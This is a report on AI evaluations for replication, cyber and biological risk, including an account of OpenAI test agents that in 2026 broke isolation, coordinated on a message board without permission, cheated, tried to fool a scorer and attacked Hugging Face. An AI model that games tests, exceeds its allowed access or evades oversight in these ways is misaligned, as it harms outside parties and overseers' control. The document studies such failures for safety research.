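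AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. On these, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Systems released since then are generally more capable and would probably score higher.

AISI nevertheless thought the 2025 systems were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks were simplified, and a real system would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. The best systems were good at early steps, such as getting money and computers, but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. An average above 60% can hide this weakness in the later steps, as the extortionist's average in the last section hid the step that usually stopped him. AISI also had no evidence that any system had spontaneously tried to replicate.

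These measurements were useful even though people still disagreed about the threat model. They showed that systems were improving quickly and which steps to examine next, but not how much harm to expect from a system that passed every test. AISI said the consequences might range from something like a very persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks. A government would want very different precautions for each, and a higher score wouldn't help it choose between them.

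### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using versions with fewer safeguards than its public products. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work separately and without internet access. Some found ways to communicate with each other and reach outside systems. They broke into computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of this was done by agents running on a research model that the company had never planned to release.

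OpenAI invited outside investigators from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

Each agent was supposed to attack a piece of test software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of these tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

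In August, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Earlier accounts had said they were looking for answers, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's data for something that would let them pass. By the time of the search, most of them had already worked out the hidden answer by cheating. They believed the scorer would also check whether they had got it in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had never included this check, and the agents' scores did not improve after they attacked another company for days.

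OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver of the incident, so the two reports differ somewhat in emphasis. The evidence is also limited. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents that it called "often-unreliable" to read the records, which were very long and left out a small part of the activity, and much of the evidence about motives comes from what the agents wrote while reasoning. But both reports describe the agents as trying to pass a test. OpenAI lists four kinds of misbehaviour that contributed, none of which is trying to survive or spread: cheating, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting each other's goals.

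### Had anyone anticipated this?

Barnes had partly anticipated this in 2024, when she told Filan that systems would become dangerous sooner if they could build up resources and communicate with their copies. In July 2026 the agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and METR found that together they achieved things they couldn't have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to take part in experiments that helped the group. Others stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information that might be useful later. This resembles a standard argument for why an AI system might try to replicate, which is that resources and freedom from oversight help with almost any goal.

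But the agents had no need to replicate, earn money, rent servers or move their weights, because OpenAI had already launched tens of thousands of them. The threat model assumed a system would have to do all this for itself, which is a natural assumption about a stolen model on the open internet. Inside a large AI company, an agent may have plenty of computing power and thousands of other agents to work with from the start. Someone who used the 2025 results to decide what to watch would have focused on identity checks and on keeping copies running, which had little to do with how this attack happened.

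The critics who had expected expert hacking to matter more than renting servers were more accurate, but one incident isn't enough to establish which threat model is better in general. An AI system might still copy itself out of a company one day, and it would then face the obstacles that AISI tested.

These agents had a narrow aim that came from their assignment, whereas people who worried about replication had mostly imagined a criminal giving the order or a system with aims of its own that lasted for months or years. Researchers had known about a less capable version of this behaviour for a decade. OpenAI recalls an old experiment in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same rewards and never finished the race.

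### Could the replication tests have caught it?

A replication test might have shown that the new model had some of the relevant skills, but it probably would not have shown that agents would use them on an outside company without being told to. Kinniment and colleagues assigned each agent a task and overrode its refusals. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it provides almost no evidence about what an agent will choose to do. AISI also assigned the tasks, and it tested the parts of replication separately.

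OpenAI was already running a difficult test of hacking skill when the attack happened, and agents that failed it were the main source of trouble. Someone looking only at their scores would have seen agents that couldn't do the task.

In hindsight, the change in how agents handled failure may be the most useful clue. In 2023 many of them got stuck in loops, and in 2025 AISI reported that some were stopping early. Testers reasonably treated this as a nuisance, since it made the agents' scores too low. But it probably also prevented some bad behavior, because an agent that stops after an hour on an impossible task won't spend three days looking for a way around it. As developers trained their systems to persist, they removed this limitation, which no threat model had listed as a safeguard.

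To catch this in advance, testers would have needed a different experiment. They could have given many agents impossible tasks and a lot of time, put a fake outside company within reach, told them nothing about attacking it, and counted how many tried. Shevlane and colleagues had wanted tests of propensity like this one, alongside tests of ability, in 2023. Two months before the attack, METR had published a study of the means, motive and opportunity of agents inside AI companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" without human knowledge or permission.

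OpenAI also had some warning from its own training runs. It says that in late May one of its teams noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the attack, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Someone looking for this could have seen it without a new test.

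A threat model of the hacking test itself might have given the testers a reason to look. It could have been short: an agent that can't solve its task leaves the test environment to find a way of passing and harms an outside company, and only the isolation of the test machines prevents this. A tester who wrote this would probably have asked how many of the tasks were impossible and what would happen if the isolation failed. Such a threat model is much easier to write in hindsight, and a team trying to list every such story in June 2026 might have produced fifty others that never happened. But this one didn't require agreement about whether replicating AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI could have checked whether the isolation held by trying to break out of the test environment before giving the agents a reason to.

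## How did tests of cyber offence change once real attacks were studied?

Security companies keep records of how people break into computer networks, so testers can build a threat model of AI-assisted hacking from real cases, which nobody could do for autonomous replication. Many nevertheless began with puzzles written for competitions. In 2025 researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere compared such puzzles with actual attacks, and this changed what they measured and how they interpreted the scores.

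### Puzzles with a hidden answer

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a player must get around the security of a small computer system to find hidden text, called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 of these exercises from four professional-level competitions so that anyone could test an AI system on them. The exercises cover six areas, including cryptography, website security and working out what an unfamiliar program does.

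Capture-the-flag puzzles are easy to score. A computer awards one point if the agent's answer matches the flag, so no expert has to judge the attempt. The competitions also provided a measure of difficulty, because they recorded how long the first human team took to solve each puzzle, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Zhang and colleagues chose recent puzzles to make it less likely that models had seen the solutions in training, and they divided each one into smaller questions to give partial credit.

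Cybench tested eight models. Without hints, the best agents solved puzzles that had taken the first human team to solve them up to 11 minutes, and no agent solved one that had taken longer. Developers soon adopted the puzzles. Anthropic started its cyber evaluations with Cybench in February 2025 and added other benchmarks later.

Zhang and colleagues thought carefully chosen puzzles could be good proxies for real hacking, but they acknowledged that each usually tests a single skill. A player also knows there is a flaw to find, and nobody is trying to catch him. He doesn't have to choose a victim, stay hidden for weeks or turn stolen files into money. If one of those steps is what limits a criminal, as in the extortion example earlier, an AI that scores better on puzzles may barely improve his chances.

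### Would attackers use the skill?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, objected to treating an AI's success on a hacking puzzle as direct evidence of risk. A tester who measures a hacking skill identifies a hazard and learns something about how often people might use it, but not whether attackers would want to use it or how much harm they would do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more victims at once, needs little expertise, or helps them get past defences.

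Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get passwords or money. Several studies had found that language models write effective phishing emails. But the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. An industry group's count of phishing fell sharply after March 2023, and the group attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away website addresses. This suggests that writing the emails was not what held phishers back. They also cite a theory that some scammers write clumsy emails on purpose, because only the most gullible people reply to them. If so, tests that rate how convincing an email is measure the wrong thing. They admit that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

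Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote their own test of 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask an AI assistant while working, phrased so that the purpose wasn't obvious. Three leading models refused no more than 10% of the questions and gave correct answers between 33% and 55% of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk to be moderate. They reasoned that an attacker would save some time but would still need to know what to ask, and couldn't attack many more people than before. Their test measured how well the models answered, so it didn't check this reasoning about what attackers would do with the answers.

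They recommend assessing the risk before building a test. They consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. They agree that any risk assessment will miss things, but reply that researchers can't test everything and need some way to choose. This reply is less persuasive for a test that needs few resources, such as Cybench.

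Lukošiūtė and Swanda's choice of test also shows a weakness in relying on what attackers do now. They complained that most benchmarks measured autonomous hacking, while real attackers were asking chat assistants for help. This was a fair description in February 2025, but by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, autonomous hacking was a real problem. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had warned that more automated attacks might soon become a concern, but a tester who relied only on records of past misuse would have started testing for them late.

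### What Google learned from its records

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had much better records than most researchers when they wrote *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Google's threat intelligence group had catalogued more than 12,000 attempts by known groups from over 20 countries to use AI in cyberattacks. Many were mundane, such as looking up published software flaws, researching a target's staff or making a fraudulent email more persuasive.

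The team combined this catalogue with detailed accounts of past break-ins and a public database of major incidents, then selected seven typical kinds of attack. These are phishing, malicious software, flooding a website with traffic, intercepting communications, exploiting flaws that nobody else knows about, and two common attacks on web applications. They preferred attacks that are frequent, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI.

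The researchers then looked for the steps that took attackers the most time, skill or money. They reasoned that these steps keep out people who lack money or skill, so an AI system that makes them easier will let more of those people carry out attacks. Finding an unknown flaw, for example, can take an expert months.

To estimate the costs, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks since 2010. The experts estimated how many days a Google colleague of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI, and what the colleague would have to buy. The team counted a phase as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

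| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the tools | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 8% | 4 of 13 |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to get in | 10% | 4 of 13 |
| Installation | Establishes a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 of 13 |
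| Command and control | Directs the captured machines | 6% | 3 of 13 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 18% | 5 of 13 |

These figures are rough. One espionage campaign, SolarWinds, raised the average cost of the last phase from $16,500 to $525,000. All 13 attacks were also exceptionally damaging, so the survey provides little evidence about which phase attacks usually fail in. Most attackers may get caught in a phase that takes only a day's work.

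Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 puzzles that required skills relevant to the bottlenecks. The puzzles came from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company that makes such tests, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. The model could run up to 30 commands per puzzle. It solved both trivial puzzles, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in its commands or kept trying minor variations of something that wasn't working. The team concluded that this model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that current AI mainly helps them work faster and on a larger scale.

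Its success also varied by skill. It solved 40% of the puzzles about avoiding detection, 30% about writing malicious software, 11% about gathering information and 6% about exploiting flaws. These percentages would fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, which add up to the 11 solved out of 50. If those are the counts, solving a few more puzzles could change the order.

The study led the team to want more attention given to reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access to a captured system, because they had found that most testers concentrated on exploiting flaws. They also wanted results that defenders could use. Evidence that AI is making a particular phase of an attack cheaper might help a company decide how to spend its security budget, which a high score on a reverse-engineering puzzle doesn't do.

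The survey supports the emphasis on reconnaissance more than the emphasis on evasion. Rodriguez and colleagues say that avoiding detection matters mostly during installation and command and control, which were the two cheapest phases. The case for testing evasion comes from their analysis of past break-ins, where they identified it as a major hurdle for malicious software, and from the model's relatively high score.

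The tests changed less than the priorities did. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed measuring how much time and money an AI system saves an attacker, but their detailed results are still percentages of puzzles solved. Pattern Labs had already built the puzzles, and the Google team used its threat models to choose among them and interpret the scores. This counts against the claim that a threat model must exist before anyone builds a test. But a threat model can still add a lot after the test is built, since a defender could not have told from an overall score of 11 out of 50 which phase to worry about.

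### Timed tasks and a simulated company

The UK's AISI measures hacking ability both by estimating the length of isolated tasks that a model can complete and by putting the model in a simulated company network to see how far it gets.

AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each isolated task. It has timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, this length is 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI limits how much text a model can process per task, which makes models easier to compare but understates what they could do with a higher limit.

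In November 2025 AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months, a figure the government publicised in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow nearly threefold at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by Lyptus Research that the length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

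Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, which would be 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 only in September 2025. This comparison is crude, because six tasks are very few and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released. Still, an official who had planned around either trend would have had much less time than she expected. AISI doesn't know whether progress has permanently sped up, and its tasks are now too easy to measure the best models well.

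A full attack on the simulated network, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full success in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

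The improvement from three finished attempts to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine of the 20 attempts in total, a gap at least this large would occur more than a third of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Officials could learn different things from these two measurements. The trend, which they had by late 2025, showed that hacking ability was growing over months rather than years. They could use it to decide how soon to prepare, but not to work out which organisations were in danger. The network result came several months later. AISI concluded from it that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks on its own, once somebody had given it access. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep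 good logs.

Neither measurement shows how an attack on a well-defended bank would go. The simulated network had no staff looking for intruders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI plans to add active defences, partly because networks without them are becoming too easy to tell the best models apart.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a sceptical response to all this. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to predict catastrophe from a benchmark score. It is weaker evidence that the model's cyber capabilities are harmless, because the developer's safeguards may have stopped some attackers and others may not yet have worked out how to use the model.

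### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI has defined two levels of hacking ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. A model is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them, without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

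These definitions describe what a model could do in the world, so OpenAI had to decide which test results would count as evidence. It analysed past incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws that were useful in practice, carrying out a whole attack, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid detection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published in November, matched each skill to a test. Capture-the-flag puzzles now covered one part of the threat model, finding flaws, while simulated networks covered whole attacks and a set of real flaws in web applications covered consistency. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was not yet High but expected models to reach that level soon.

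In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the new model did no better on the puzzles than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It succeeded on 90% of the web application tests, up from 87%. It improved most on the simulated networks, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts, which is even more generous than the ten attempts allowed in AISI's replication tests.

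OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but it could not rule this out because the model had reached the warning level on all three tests. OpenAI considered reaching that level necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. However, the security company Irregular gave the model a harder test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, and the model solved none of the challenges.

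The decision therefore depended on both the scores and the standard of proof OpenAI applied. If OpenAI had required proof that a model was High before adding safeguards, the same scores would have led to the opposite decision. The two models' scores also differed less than their labels suggest. OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to be High, but on the web application tests OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the difference between 87% and 90% is about three of the 102 attempts. OpenAI's leadership also considered other evidence, so this difference may not have been decisive.

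OpenAI used the same reasoning in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

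On 1 September OpenAI went further and concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. In later expert-led assessments against a well-protected web browser and operating system, Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

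This evidence is much closer to the definition than a puzzle score is, because Astra found new flaws in real software that people had tried hard to protect. OpenAI still had to use its judgement, because the definition requires success against "many" critical systems and the published examples cover very few. The examples also don't include a complete attack on a defended organisation, but OpenAI didn't need one because a model can qualify by meeting either half of the definition.

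Meanwhile, a real attack, the Hugging Face incident, had led OpenAI to expand its threat model to include harm by Astra acting without permission as well as harm by malicious users. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that its agents had been attempting during the incident and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get at these targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This tests what a model will choose to do, but OpenAI designed it around an incident that had already happened, so Astra's result is weak evidence about how it would behave in a different situation.

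### Did the puzzles give useful warning?

The puzzles did give OpenAI some warning. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, December 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's puzzles in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it expected this trend to continue and was planning as though each new model could be High. It first judged a model to be High about two months later. People who tracked AISI's puzzles could also have seen the change coming. DIGIT reports that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025.

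The rise from 27% to 76% in the share of puzzles solved may overstate how much the models' skill improved. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to keep working on a task for much longer than earlier models could. In February 2026, OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if a model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. If it used the same rule in 2025 and the puzzles were all equally hard, the success rate per attempt would have risen from about 3% to 11%. That is still a large improvement, but it doesn't mean the later model could reliably do three quarters of what a professional does.

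Puzzle scores were most useful for deciding when to prepare and when to build harder tests. Both could begin before anyone knew exactly which attacks to fear, and a false warning would do little harm in either case. The scores were much less useful for deciding which models needed stronger safeguards. By February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor had the same puzzle score, but OpenAI treated only GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

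## Does a high test score mean a high risk? The evidence from biology

There are few real biological attacks to study, so testers who want to know whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon have relied on experts to describe the path to harm. The experts did this before developers wrote most of their tests, but people still disagree about what a high score on those tests means.

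### Experts first, then tests

Casagrande told a US Senate forum that his firm had been helping AI developers with biological tests and safeguards since February 2023 (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, 2023). Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a similar six-month project, in which the company spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts who tried to get harmful information out of one of its models. They started with threat models, asking what information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurate the AI model would have to be, and how often.

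One alarming answer from a model is weak evidence of danger, because an attacker needs many correct pieces of information. If he needs 20 independent answers and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, he will get all 20 right only about 12% of the time, unless he knows enough to spot the mistakes.

The experts found that the model could sometimes give detailed, accurate, expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic judged that the effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast" and might become a real danger within two or three years. By the end of the project, Anthropic had more experiments to run than at the start, including one comparing a model with a search engine.

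OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a comparison of this kind. The threat model had five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote one research task for each. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students did all five tasks. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. Graders scored the written answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Participants who missed a basic step got no accuracy points for the advanced steps that depended on it, so the scoring followed the logic of the threat model.

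GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each group, the study could have detected only very large effects. Only the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain doesn't show that experts benefit more from the same system.

OpenAI admitted that it didn't know how large a gain would be worrying. Knowing the five stages had helped it decide what to ask, but not how good an answer had to be to make an attack more likely. Participants' searches also suggested that dangerous information was easier to find online than OpenAI had expected, which leaves less for an AI system to add. Nobody in the study made anything, and OpenAI noted that information alone isn't enough to create a biological threat.

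### What a high score leaves open

Most later tests were cheaper than this. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, covers what eight developers had published. Sets of questions that a computer can mark made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. AI systems already scored close to perfect on most of the public sets.

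These sets differ a good deal in quality. Ho and Berg thought that one widely used set read like a science quiz. Another requires the AI system to find errors inserted into published laboratory instructions. It is unclear how closely these errors resemble the ones people make in practice, and a real user could look up the correct instructions. Ho and Berg had more confidence in the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about solving practical laboratory problems and have answers that are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best AI systems had scored higher.

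*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes the resulting argument as the head of an AI company might hear it. Some people tell her that a system that outscores nearly everyone in a biology olympiad could soon teach terrorists to make a deadly flu. Others reply that the system is only repeating what anyone could have looked up.

Ho and Berg argue that low scores are more informative than high ones. A system that knows little virology probably can't do much to help an amateur make a virus, but a system that knows a lot may still not be much help, because the amateur may get stuck on something the questions don't cover. As AI systems approached perfect scores, the tests lost most of their value because the scores were no longer low enough to be reassuring.

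Sceptics say the questions may leave out two main things, tacit knowledge and infrastructure. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people find hard to put into words. Laboratory workers, for example, learn by practice to keep samples free of contamination and to recognise healthy cells by eye. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts see tacit knowledge as one of several reasons why it is hard to measure how much AI improves people's biological abilities. Infrastructure is also an obstacle, because a well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive and difficult to acquire without anybody noticing.

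Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but think people can overstate them. Expert virologists don't seem to consider manual skill much more important than other obstacles, some tacit knowledge can be tested in writing, and many people already have access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg conclude that the evaluations neither provided strong evidence that AI systems could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons nor ruled it out.

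They could say even less about the unpublished tests. Anthropic had reported a trial in which people using only the internet scored 25%, and it had set the level for "significant additional risk" at five times that baseline, or 125%. It hadn't said whether scores could exceed 100%. Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, but disclosing a test's scoring range is unlikely to help a terrorist.

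*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls more generally for more precise threat models of how AI would increase the risk of physical harm, and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. This criticism partly concerns construct validity, but it also suggests that the experts' early threat models were too rough. The experts had listed the stages of an attack without establishing which stage stops most people.

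### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly gave 77 people access to AI systems and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

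Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together represent making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave them no technical help. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The study's two funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised on the design but did not control it.

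| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The researchers had specified in advance that the main outcome would be completion of the core sequence. The AI group did slightly worse on this, by a margin well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing outside the body). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour about 6% of the time, so this is suggestive evidence. The gap among regular attenders is less likely to be due to chance, but it was one of several comparisons.

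Only nine people finished the core sequence, so Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the interval runs from a modest disadvantage to a large benefit. The estimated probability that AI helps at least a little is about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

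They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. The 21 results aren't independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. Still, they are consistent with AI helping people get started, even if it didn't help more of them finish.

### What the trial can exclude

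The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models don't have a very large effect on novices like the participants. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core sequence, and the researchers had planned for an even bigger gap. According to their statistical model, AI is unlikely to triple a novice's chance of success at a typical task.

The trial can't rule out that AI doubled the odds of finishing the core sequence. If it had, about 12% of people would have finished instead of 7%, and a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. Reading "no significant difference" as "no difference" is therefore a mistake, and in this field it could have serious consequences.

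The setting could have made the tasks easier or harder than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and make every stage work together, but could also spend longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask a friend for help. The participants may not have been very good at using AI. All of them had four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for analysis. Those who used AI more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system, perhaps because they needed to see the work done.

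The results also provide little evidence about people who already have some training. The AI systems in the trial often recommended the wrong materials, which a novice may not notice but a trained biologist may notice and ask again. As of October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable trial with that year's models. Even GPT-5 was available to participants only for about the last two weeks.

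The trial changed what a threat modeller should believe about which steps are hard for beginners. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge usually learned from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. The other two core tasks were much harder than the experts had expected. In one of them, people struggled partly because they had to choose the right materials, and the AI systems often chose the wrong ones. A better model might fix that problem, since it came from the systems' answers rather than from people's manual skill.

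### From a score to a probability

A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would like to know how much more likely an epidemic becomes, which a completion rate doesn't measure. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has proposed a way to estimate changes in risk from test scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts with scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack. It divides a scenario into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. Researchers first estimate these for attackers without AI, then ask experts how much each estimate would change if an AI system reached a given test score. The approach is meant to cover biological weapons, but SaferAI has mostly tried it on cyberattacks.

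The experts' part is called structured expert elicitation. Each expert makes an estimate alone, discusses it with the others and then revises it. The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot. The researchers told experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malicious software without AI. They then showed them puzzles from Cybench and asked what the chance would be if each puzzle were the hardest one the group's AI system could solve. The average estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely.

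A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modeled nine scenarios as Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which arrows show which factors depend on which others, and each factor has a probability distribution. A computer picks a value for every factor from the ranges the experts gave, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. This gives a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

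The calculation can't make up for poor estimates. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effects of AI. Nine accepted, and they covered only one scenario. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. The team used AI-simulated experts for the other scenarios. Where it could compare the two groups, their estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, and hopes that publishing them will help experts find out where they disagree.

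In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, Righetti applied similar reasoning to one scenario, in which an individual or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. He estimated how many people have various levels of scientific training, what share of them could make such a virus, how many would get past the authorities, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

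He put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year without further help from AI, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. He then supposed that AI enabled an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped attackers plan. Without new safeguards, the chance would rise to 1.0% a year, with an interval from 0.15% to 13%.

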